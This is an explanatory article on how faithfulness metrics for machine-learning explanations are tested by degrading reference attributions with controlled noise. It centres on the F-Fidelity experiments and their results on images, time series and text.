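# Testing faithfulness metrics on explanations degraded by controlled noise

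## Why faithfulness metrics need a test of their own

A faithfulness metric scores an explanation of a machine-learning model's output by how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used to reach that output. Explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make neural networks and other opaque models intelligible to people, has produced many explainers (methods that generate explanations). Two explainers often give conflicting explanations of the same output, and researchers use faithfulness metrics to choose between them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, of which faithfulness is one aspect, and sorts the measures into 41 groups. A metric can also be wrong, and for a real neural network there is usually no correct explanation to check it against. One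 way to test a metric is to damage a good explanation by known amounts and see whether the scores get worse as the damage increases.

### Attributions, faithful and plausible

Most of the explainers in this line of work return an attribution: one importance score for each element of the input, where an element may be a word, a pixel or a moment in a time series. Take the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", an example from Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*. A model that sorts film reviews classes the phrase as positive, and an explainer might return these scores (the numbers are invented):

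| a | gorgeous | witty | seductive | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, one explainer uses the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word draws on the others. It ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest. A second explainer measures how much a tiny change in each word's internal representation affects the output, and it ranks "a" and "movie" highest.

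Nearly everyone would prefer "gorgeous" and "seductive", but that preference is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. It produces convincing prose about a model's decision, with no guarantee that the prose matches what the model did. In the film review, the odd-looking explanation could be the faithful one. If most of the training reviews that opened with "a" happened to be positive, the model may have come to rely on that word.

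### Removal metrics

The basic difficulty, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, is that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Removal metrics address this by measuring how the model responds to changes in its input. The evaluator takes an attribution and chooses a sparsity level, which is the share of the input to treat as the explanation, such as the top 20% of the words. The evaluator then deletes either those elements or all the others, for instance by turning pixels black or dropping words, and runs the model again. If the explanation is faithful, deleting it should change the output a lot, and deleting everything else should change it little.

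Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, write the two versions as follows:

Fid⁺ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) − 1(f(xᵢ − xᵢ⊙mᵢ) = yᵢ) ]

Fid⁻ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) − 1(f(xᵢ⊙mᵢ) = yᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of test inputs, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer on input xᵢ, and yᵢ is the correct label. The mask mᵢ is 1 for elements in the explanation and 0 elsewhere, so xᵢ⊙mᵢ (element-by-element multiplication) keeps only the explanation, and xᵢ − xᵢ⊙mᵢ keeps only the rest. 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fid⁺ is the accuracy lost when the explanation is removed from the input, and Fid⁻ is the accuracy lost when only the explanation is kept. A faithful explanation should have a high Fid⁺ and a low Fid⁻.

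A toy model makes this concrete. It gives 2 points each for "gorgeous" and "seductive", 1 point for "witty" and none for "a" and "movie", and it answers "positive" if the total is at least 2. The whole phrase has 5 points, so the model answers correctly. Three possible two-word explanations score as follows:

| Explanation | Points after removing it | Fid⁺ | Points when only it stays | Fid⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
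| gorgeous, seductive | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| gorgeous, witty | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| a, movie | 5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The two metrics disagree even in this example. "Gorgeous, witty" has a perfect Fid⁻ but the worst Fid⁺ in the table, because "seductive" alone is enough for a positive answer. The scores also depend on the sparsity level. If the explanation is a single word, removing "gorgeous" leaves 3 points, so the answer stays positive and Fid⁺ drops to 0, even though the attribution ranks the words correctly. Zheng and colleagues point out that nobody knows what share to remove without a correct explanation.

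Many evaluators therefore remove elements step by step and record the model's performance after each step as a curve. If the explanation is faithful, performance should drop early when the most relevant elements are removed first (MoRF) and late when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). With the invented scores above, MoRF lowers the toy model's score from 5 points to 3 and then to 1, so the answer flips at the second removal, while under LeRF it doesn't flip until the last word is removed. Fid⁺ is one point on the MoRF curve, and Fid⁻ is one point on the LeRF curve.

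### Out-of-distribution inputs

A phrase with missing words or a photograph covered in grey squares is an out-of-distribution input. It is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output on it is unreliable. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a constant value. One network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the clean pictures to 0.5% on the damaged ones. Networks of the same design trained from scratch on the damaged pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still there, and the first network failed mainly because the damaged pictures were unlike its training data. Inputs unlike the training data can also produce a high Fid⁺.

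The result then depends partly on how the evaluator fills the gaps left by removed words. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, the film phrase has a positive score of 0.78. When they delete everything except "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, and these two words do better than 92% of random word pairs. When they fill the gaps with words from other reviews instead, the score is 0.61, and the two words do better than 68% of random pairs. The largest gap was on a real task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where attention-based explanations of a Llama 3.2 model beat random choices 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement words. Across 28 comparisons, changing the method moved five over the paper's threshold for positive evidence.

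Hooker and colleagues' answer was ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explainer, ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test picture, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and records its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A sharper fall in accuracy indicates a better explainer. They tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using a deliberately reversed ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which would have made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the 12 uninformative features were gone. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the retrained network is no longer the model that the explainer explained.

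Retraining can also let the new network learn the class from which pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the model must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explainer marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out, but the new network can still learn the class from the position of the hole. Accuracy does not fall, so the good explainer gets a low score. Rong and colleagues also trained a network on only the removal patterns for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For one explainer, it reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

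The leak may also explain much of the conflict between MoRF and LeRF. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers under both orders. When they filled the missing pixels with a fixed colour, the two rankings had a rank correlation of −0.01, where 1 means full agreement. When they instead filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the holes hard to detect, the correlation rose to 0.61. It was nearly as high without retraining, at 0.58, so their method, ROAD, skips retraining.

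ROAD does not fix every problem with ROAR. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. A likely reason is that blurring groups the removed pixels into larger patches. On a set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing half of each picture as scattered random pixels and 28% after removing half as one random rectangle. Neither choice uses information about the model, yet by ROAR's standard the rectangle looks like a far better explanation.

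### Disagreement between metrics

Given these different weaknesses, faithfulness metrics unsurprisingly do not all rank the same explainer first. In the most recent large comparison, *DocXEval*, from October 2026, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 explainers to four document-processing models on eight datasets and compared how the metrics ranked the explainers. Five metrics agreed strongly, including sufficiency and two summaries of the MoRF and LeRF curves. Sensitivity-N, which checks whether the scores of a random group of elements add up to the change from removing that group, correlated only moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and Monotonicity showed no correlation with the rest.

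The reasons for those two are fairly mundane. Monotonicity gives a 1 only if the model's output rises at every step as elements are restored from least to most important. A little noise is enough to produce a 0, and most scores were 0. Infidelity gave nearly identical values to almost all explainers. The agreement among the other five is harder to interpret. Saifullah and colleagues derive some of these metrics from the same or very similar removal curves, and all five replace what they remove with the same values. If those values mislead the model, the five metrics could agree and still be wrong.

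Explainers that score well overall can still disagree with each other. Three explainers did best across all the criteria in *DocXEval*. For one model that reads both the text and the image of a scanned page, Saifullah and colleagues computed what share of the top 10% of elements belonged to the image. The share was 0.18 for Integrated Gradients, 0.59 for Occlusion and 0.83 for raw attention. The raw attention figure is somewhat distorted because that method cannot assign importance to a word's position on the page. But a developer using the other two would still reach opposite conclusions about whether the model relies mainly on the image.

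Some of the disagreement between metrics comes from their definitions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three common metrics. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the part of the input that the explanation selects is removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only that part is kept (0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06 in the film example with deletion). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that the attribution predicts for an altered input and the change that occurs. They show that any two of these metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They argue that "faithfulness" leaves several choices open, which have to be justified by what the explanation is used for. If they are right, better engineering will remove only part of the disagreement.

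### Why human annotations do not settle the matter

An alternative is to ask people which words or pixels matter and count the overlap with the attribution, and several datasets include such annotations. Zheng and colleagues object that the annotations record how humans understand the input, which may not be how the model processes it. Basu and Chakraborty tested three language models on about 400 examples each. For every model, the correlation between overlap with human annotations and their own measure of faithfulness was below 0.04 in absolute value. With samples that small, they could have missed a weak link. Their measure is also a removal metric, so its flaws might partly explain the near-zero correlations.

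The stronger objection holds regardless of the metric. Suppose an attribution for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass. Either the explainer has failed, or it has correctly shown that the model relies on grass. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that a person looking at the picture cannot tell which. *DocXEval* reports a real example from a collection of tobacco industry documents, where words such as "tobacco" and "cigarette" ranked among the most important for several unrelated document types. A human annotator would be unlikely to mark these words as reasons to classify a page as a letter, but the model may well use them. If it does, an annotation-based metric would give a correct explanation a lower score.

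### The degraded series

Zheng and colleagues propose a way to rank explanations by quality without knowing the correct one. They start from an attribution that they have reason to think is good, called the reference explanation, and mix in increasing proportions of random noise. The reference and its damaged versions form a degraded series, and each member is a level. Random noise carries no information about the model, so every added portion should make the explanation less faithful. The ranking from least to most noise, called the constructed order, can therefore serve as the correct answer that a metric's scores have to reproduce. They used this test on images, time series and text to compare their metric, F-Fidelity, with older ones. The test depends on the reference being good to begin with. Other researchers avoid this assumption by working with transparent models whose exact explanation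 is known.

To say how well a metric reproduces the constructed order, one needs a number for the agreement between two rankings. The usual choice is the Spearman correlation. If there are n items and no ties, and d is the difference between an item's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones and near 0 if there is no consistent relation. Here is an example with four levels and invented Fid⁺ scores:

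| Noise | Constructed rank | Fid⁺ | Rank by Fid⁺ | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.58 | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 3 | 0.37 | 3 | 0 |
| 60% | 4 | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Large misplacements lower ρ much more than small ones. If the metric had swapped the cleanest and noisiest levels and ranked the middle two correctly, the sum would be 18 and ρ would be −0.8.

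Zheng and colleagues correlate the raw scores with the constructed order, in which the rank number rises with the noise. Fid⁺ should fall as noise increases and Fid⁻ should rise, so the ideal correlation in their tables is −1 for Fid⁺ and +1 for Fid⁻. When some scores tie, the short formula no longer holds, and one computes an ordinary correlation on averaged ranks instead. If a metric gives every level the same score, the correlation is undefined.

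## Adding noise to image, time-series and text explanations: the F-Fidelity experiments

Zheng and colleagues built their degraded series to test F-Fidelity, a removal metric they developed, against three older metrics: plain Fidelity (Fid⁺ and Fid⁻ as defined above), ROAR, and R-Fidelity, a milder form of Fidelity that deletes only part of what the explanation marks. F-Fidelity was best or joint best in most comparisons, but on one set of images it too got the order of the noise levels badly wrong.

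### Making the six levels

Each series has six levels: the undamaged reference and five versions with increasing proportions of noise.

| Input | Dataset | Models | Reference explainers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet, vision transformer | SmoothGrad Squared, GradCAM, LayerCAM | 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2 |
| Time series | PAM | LSTM, CNN | Integrated Gradients | 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 |
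| Time series | Boiler | LSTM, CNN | Integrated Gradients | 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2 |
| Text | SST2, BoolQ | LSTM, transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. PAM contains sensor recordings of people doing eight kinds of activity, and Boiler contains machine measurements for detecting mechanical faults. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions. ResNet and CNN are convolutional networks, which detect local patterns. An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time, and a transformer uses attention to relate all parts of the input to each other. All the models are small. The ResNet has nine layers, the vision transformer has six, and the text transformers have two and four.

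The four explainers all use gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change somewhere in the model or its input. SmoothGrad Squared makes many noisy copies of a picture, computes the gradient for every pixel of each copy, and averages the squared gradients. (This noise is separate from the noise later used to degrade the attribution.) GradCAM works on a late layer of the network, where a coarse grid of detectors covers the picture, and returns a smooth heat map of the regions that favoured the chosen class. LayerCAM resembles GradCAM but weights each grid position separately. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Zheng and colleagues trust these references because the explainers are well established, and do not check the references separately.

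The paper also gives no formula for the noise. It describes adding "different ratios of random noise", and the project page, *Finetune Fidelity (F-Fidelity)*, is no more specific. For time series and text, the experiments add noise to the importance score of each step or word. For images, one sentence places the noise "in the image", but the rest of the paper makes clear that the experiments degrade the explanation and leave the image unchanged. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to get the exact operation from the code linked on the project page.

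The choice matters. A noise ratio of 0.4 could mean a blend of 60% reference and 40% noise, or the full reference plus noise scaled by 0.4. Here are both for the film phrase from the previous section, with invented noise values:

| Word | Reference | Noise | Blend at 0.4 | Addition at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| gorgeous | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| witty | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
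| seductive | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| movie | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

After blending, the top two words are "a" and "gorgeous", while after addition they are still "gorgeous" and "seductive", as in the reference. A removal metric that treats two words as the explanation would therefore delete the same words for the reference and the version with added noise, and return the same score, however good the metric is. The operations also differ at the last level, 1.0, where blending leaves pure noise but addition keeps the whole reference. Both produce the same constructed order, but the gaps between neighbouring levels differ, so one version of the test may be much harder than the other.

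### R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity

At a sparsity level of 60%, plain Fidelity blanks out 60% of a picture at once, and the result looks like nothing in the training data. R-Fidelity limits the damage. Several of the same researchers introduced it in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2024), for models whose inputs are graphs, meaning nodes joined by links. The evaluator takes the s top-ranked elements, deletes a random share α⁺ of them, and records whether the model still answers correctly. After many random draws, the score is

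RFid⁺ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ 1(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) − P(f(χ⁺(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) ]

where χ⁺(xᵢ) is the input after a random deletion and P is the probability of a correct answer, which the evaluator estimates from the draws. RFid⁻ is the same except that the deletions come from outside the explanation, at a share α⁻. If both shares are 1, nothing is random any more and the formulas reduce to plain Fidelity.

Zheng and colleagues see two remaining problems. Some models become unreliable after even a small deletion, and half of a large explanation is still a large part of the input. F-Fidelity deals with the first by fine-tuning (further training) and with the second by a cap on the number of deletions:

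1. Copy the model. Continue training the copy on ordinary training inputs with a random share of their elements missing, up to a limit β.
2. For each test input, rank the elements by the attribution and choose a sparsity level, as for any removal metric.
3. Delete a random share α of the elements in the explanation (for Fid⁺) or outside it (for Fid⁻), but never more than a share β of the whole input.
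4. Run the fine-tuned copy on the result, repeat with new random draws, and average.

For an input with D elements, the cap sets α⁺ = min(α⁺, βD/s) and α⁻ = min(α⁻, βD/(D − s)). The defaults are β = 0.1, α = 0.5 for both directions, and 50 draws. Because the masks used in fine-tuning do not depend on any explainer, the gaps cannot reveal the class through an explainer's choices, as they could in ROAR, and the same fine-tuned copy can be used to test every explanation. However, the scores describe this copy rather than the original model, and the two models' answers agree less as β grows.

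A CIFAR-100 picture has 1,024 pixels. At a sparsity level of 60%, the explanation has 614 of them, and the three metrics delete very different amounts:

| Metric | Pixels deleted for Fid⁺ | Pixels deleted for Fid⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 614 | 410 |
| R-Fidelity | 307 | 205 |
| F-Fidelity | 102 | 102 |

With the default settings, the cap applies from 20% sparsity upwards. F-Fidelity then deletes a tenth of the image's pixels for Fid⁺, and a higher sparsity level only widens the pool from which it draws them.

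Gentle deletion can fail to separate good explanations from bad ones. In the toy model from the previous section, plain Fid⁺ gave "gorgeous, seductive" a 1 and "a, movie" a 0. If the evaluator deletes only one word from each explanation, the phrase keeps at least 3 points and the answer stays positive, so both explanations get 0. The metric therefore depends on inputs close enough to the model's decision threshold for a small deletion to change the answer, and a large test set will contain some.

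F-Fidelity is also faster than ROAR when there are several explanations to compare. Evaluating two explainers on Tiny-ImageNet took 7,378 seconds with ROAR and 4,026 with F-Fidelity, including 2,925 for its single fine-tuning run. At those rates, a six-level series would take more than five hours with ROAR and less than two with F-Fidelity. Cutting the draws from 50 to 10 reduces the evaluation time per explainer from about 550 seconds to 180. In a check on 400 pictures of coloured digits, the number of draws, α and β had little effect on how well F-Fidelity recovered the constructed order.

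### Macro and micro correlation

Since nobody knows the right sparsity level, Zheng and colleagues compute every metric at 19 levels, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 percentage points. They then compare the scores with the constructed order in two ways. For the macro correlation, they plot a metric's score against sparsity for each of the six noise levels, take the area under each curve, and compute the Spearman correlation between the six areas and the constructed order. For the micro correlation, they compute the Spearman correlation at each sparsity level and average the 19 results.

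The F-Fidelity paper labels the correlation for Fid⁺ "MoRF" (ideally −1) and the one for Fid⁻ "LeRF" (ideally +1). It also correlates the MoRF and LeRF scores with each other, where the ideal is −1. With six levels, swapping two neighbouring levels in the ranking moves a perfect −1 to −0.94.

A metric can get a strong macro correlation more easily than a strong micro one, because a few sparsity levels with large gaps in the right order can dominate the areas, even if the metric misorders the noise levels everywhere else. Something similar seems to have happened with plain Fidelity on Tiny-ImageNet with GradCAM, where the macro MoRF correlation was −0.97 and the micro correlation only −0.42. In a case study of a single picture from that dataset, Fidelity and ROAR did not separate the 0.2 and 0.4 noise levels at sparsity levels below about 25%, while R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity did.

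F-Fidelity can also help find the right sparsity level. Zheng and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions about the model and the explainer, that F-Fidelity's Fid⁺ rises until the explanation covers the most influential group of elements and eventually falls. Curves for coloured digits of known size roughly followed this pattern.

### Results on pictures

These are the macro MoRF correlations for all seven picture experiments, where −1 is ideal:

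| Dataset, model, reference explainer | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
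| CIFAR-100, vision transformer, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.94 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, vision transformer, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.82 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The macro LeRF correlation was a perfect 1.00 in all 28 cases, so on pictures only MoRF separates the metrics.

With SmoothGrad Squared as the reference, R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity recovered the order perfectly for both models and both datasets, but the two older metrics, Fidelity and ROAR, did not. The gap was wider in the micro correlations. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, Fidelity had a correlation of only −0.36 and ROAR −0.54, while R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity stayed at −1.00.

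The results were different for GradCAM on CIFAR-100. ROAR's correlation of 0.99 means that it put the six noise levels in almost exactly the reverse order, scoring the noisiest explanation as the most faithful. Plain Fidelity did nearly the same, and R-Fidelity's scores had little relation to the noise. F-Fidelity did best at −0.60, which Zheng and colleagues call a "strong negative correlation", but this is still far from the right order. A metric could get −0.60 by putting one level three places from where it belongs and swapping two others. With LayerCAM, F-Fidelity's correlation is −0.26, and its micro correlation of −0.50 has a spread of 0.61, so the order varied widely between sparsity levels. Zheng and colleagues write that F-Fidelity "maintains its superior performance" here, which is true only in comparison with the other three metrics.

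The F-Fidelity paper attributes Fidelity's failures to out-of-distribution inputs, and ROAR's to leaked information and possibly incomplete training. These causes don't explain why F-Fidelity falls short on CIFAR-100. The references may have been poor. GradCAM's grid is much coarser than the image, so its heat map may be too vague to single out the pixels that matter in an image only 32 pixels wide. On Tiny-ImageNet, where images are twice as wide, F-Fidelity reached −1.00 with the same explainer. But LeRF ranked the CIFAR-100 levels perfectly under all four metrics, which would be unlikely if the reference were worthless. Noise also breaks a smooth heat map into scattered pixels, which could shift the scores whether or not the map was any good. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

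One of the printed figures for F-Fidelity with GradCAM on CIFAR-100 must be wrong. The paper gives micro correlations of −0.71 between MoRF and the constructed order, 1.00 between LeRF and the constructed order, and −1.00 between MoRF and LeRF. If LeRF matches the constructed order exactly, its correlation with MoRF must also be −0.71. R-Fidelity's figures for the same case have a smaller mismatch, 0.09 against 0.01, while the LayerCAM figures are consistent. The errors are probably in the correlations between MoRF and LeRF. If so, they don't affect the correlations with the constructed order, but they make F-Fidelity look more consistent than it was.

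Zheng and colleagues tested what each part of F-Fidelity contributes by comparing plain Fidelity, Fidelity computed on the fine-tuned copy, and full F-Fidelity, using CIFAR-100, the ResNet and SmoothGrad Squared. Fine-tuning alone helped a good deal, and full F-Fidelity did better still. The comparison left out random partial deletion without fine-tuning, which is R-Fidelity. R-Fidelity had already reached −1.00 in the same setting, so this comparison cannot show that fine-tuning is needed. The GradCAM and LayerCAM results on CIFAR-100 are better evidence for F-Fidelity over R-Fidelity, but the two metrics differ there in both the fine-tuning and the cap, and either could be responsible for the improvement.

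Zheng and colleagues also applied F-Fidelity to two explainers without degrading their explanations: GradCAM and Saliency Map, which uses the plain gradient for each pixel. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradCAM had the higher Fid⁺ (0.229 against 0.202) and the lower Fid⁻ (0.055 against 0.105), and it also did better on both measures on a sample of ImageNet pictures. They take this as confirmation of F-Fidelity, because GradCAM's maps are more focused and Saliency Map's are noisier. This argument rests on plausibility, since the comparison has no ranking known by construction to check the result against.

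### Results on time series and text

On time series, LeRF is no longer perfect. Each cell gives the macro MoRF correlation first and the macro LeRF correlation second:

| Dataset, model | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM, LSTM | −1.00 / 1.00 | −1.00 / 1.00 | −1.00 / 1.00 | −1.00 / 1.00 |
| PAM, CNN | 0.78 / 0.96 | −0.90 / −0.71 | −1.00 / 1.00 | −1.00 / 1.00 |
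| Boiler, LSTM | −0.98 / 0.22 | −0.99 / 0.36 | −1.00 / 0.53 | −1.00 / 0.86 |
| Boiler, CNN | −1.00 / 0.91 | −1.00 / 0.86 | −1.00 / 1.00 | −1.00 / 1.00 |

PAM has the smallest steps between noise levels, which should make it the hardest series to rank. With the LSTM, all four metrics still have perfect macro correlations and differ only in their micro correlations. On LeRF, Fidelity reaches 0.74 and ROAR 0.80, while the other two reach 1.00. With the CNN, plain Fidelity gets the MoRF order mostly backwards, and ROAR does the same with LeRF. Both models were tested with the same data and type of explainer, so a metric that works on one model can fail on another trained for the same task.

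Boiler with the LSTM reverses the pattern from the pictures. Here every metric does well on MoRF, and the differences are in LeRF, where F-Fidelity's 0.86 is clearly the best. For Fidelity and ROAR, the micro correlations on Boiler do not exist, because at some sparsity levels the metric gave different explanations the same rank. The macro correlation conceals this completely: plain Fidelity has a macro MoRF correlation of −0.98 on a dataset where it sometimes cannot tell the levels apart at all. R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity are close on the micro measure. With the LSTM, they reach −0.79 and −0.78 on MoRF, and 0.69 and 0.79 on LeRF. (The paper prints ROAR's macro MoRF figure for the LSTM as −0.99 ± 0.20. If the second number is a standard deviation, it is impossibly large for values that cannot go below −1, and is probably a misprint for 0.02.)

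On text, the metrics perform almost equally well. Zheng and colleagues left ROAR out of these experiments. For the other three metrics, every macro correlation on SST2 and BoolQ is perfect except plain Fidelity's −0.94 on SST2 with the transformer, which reflects a single swap of neighbouring noise levels. With the LSTM on SST2, F-Fidelity's micro MoRF correlation is −0.99, negligibly worse than the −1.00 of the two simpler metrics, which don't use fine-tuning.

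Zheng and colleagues report an accuracy of 62.8% for the LSTM on BoolQ, where about 62% of the questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would do about as well. If the LSTM does something close to that, it uses very little of the question, and there is little for an explanation to get right or wrong. It would then be surprising that all three metrics agree perfectly with the constructed order, and it would help to know how large the differences between the levels were.

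### Sensitivity to missing input

Zheng and colleagues explain the contrast between pictures and text by how well the models cope with missing input. They deleted a random 5% or 10% of each input and measured accuracy, for the original models and for the fine-tuned copies. These are the figures for 0% and 10%:

| Dataset, model | Original, 0% | Original, 10% | Fine-tuned, 0% | Fine-tuned, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
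| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 73.2 | 41.8 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 50.3 | 39.9 | 46.9 | 47.3 |
| Boiler, LSTM | 80.1 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 73.2 |
| Boiler, CNN | 82.2 | 57.9 | 86.4 | 63.9 |
| SST2, LSTM | 82.5 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 79.2 |
| SST2, transformer | 80.9 | 73.3 | 80.7 | 78.9 |

The original ResNet loses 31 points of accuracy when a tenth of the pixels are missing, while the SST2 LSTM loses fewer than 3 when a tenth of the words are. If a model barely reacts to random gaps, any drop after a targeted deletion probably reflects the importance of what was deleted, and plain Fidelity should be good enough. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy under random deletion first, then using F-Fidelity if it falls sharply and a simpler metric if it holds up. The test takes little compute, and as a rough guide it fits their results.

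On Boiler, a model's sensitivity to missing input does not predict how well the metrics rank the noise levels. The CNN loses 24 points when input is missing and the LSTM loses 19, yet plain Fidelity ranks the levels much better on the CNN, with a LeRF correlation of 0.91 against 0.22. After fine-tuning, the CNN still loses 22 points, but F-Fidelity's macro correlations on it are perfect.

The ResNet on CIFAR-100 is the clearest counterexample. Its sensitivity to missing pixels is the same whichever explainer supplies the reference, but plain Fidelity's MoRF correlation was −0.68 with SmoothGrad Squared and 0.81 with GradCAM. Losing a random tenth of the pixels barely affects the fine-tuned copy, yet F-Fidelity's correlation was only −0.60 with GradCAM and −0.26 with LayerCAM. This may be partly because fine-tuning prepares the copy for the number of missing pixels but not for their position.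 Pixels can be missing anywhere in the training pictures, but when the metric computes Fid⁺ at a sparsity level of 20%, it deletes half of the pixels in the top-ranked fifth of the picture and no others.

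## What agreement with the constructed order proves

How much a metric's perfect agreement with the constructed order proves depends on two assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that more noise makes the explanation less faithful. The second is that the metric responds to that loss of faithfulness and not to something else that noise changes.

### When more noise makes an explanation worse

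Whether noise makes an explanation worse depends on the reference. Suppose that each element of an input has a true importance g, that the reference gives it the score a, and that the noise u is independent of both. If noise makes up a share t of the mixture, the degraded explanation is

m = (1 − t)a + tu.

As a measure of quality, take the correlation between an explanation's scores and the true importances across the elements of the input, and call the reference's own correlation r. The noise is unrelated to g, so only the first term of the mixture contributes to its covariance with g, which is (1 − t)rσₐσ_g. The variance of m is (1 − t)²σₐ² + t²σᵤ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

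corr(m, g) = r · (1 − t)σₐ / √((1 − t)²σₐ² + t²σᵤ²).

The factor after r does not involve the truth at all. It starts at 1, falls steadily as t grows, and reaches 0 when only noise is left. These are the values for a reference and noise of equal spread:

| Noise share | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reference (r = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0 |
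| Worthless reference (r = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted reference (r = −0.5) | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0 |

The constructed order matches the true order only in the top row. If the reference is worthless, there is no true order to recover, and if it is inverted, adding noise improves the explanation. If the noise is added to the full reference instead of blended with it, the factor becomes 1/√(1 + t²), which falls only to 0.71 at t = 1, but the condition on r is the same.

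This condition is easy to meet because any positive r is enough. Even a poor reference with r = 0.1 produces a correct constructed order, so a metric's agreement with that order does not show that the reference was faithful. But nobody can check the sign of r without knowing g, and the metric's agreement cannot establish it either, because an inverted metric agrees perfectly with the order constructed from an inverted reference.

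Integrated Gradients, the reference in all the time-series and text experiments, calls for particular caution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that complete and linear explainers, which include Integrated Gradients and the popular method SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at telling how the model responds to changes near the input. An explainer is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as a black picture. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

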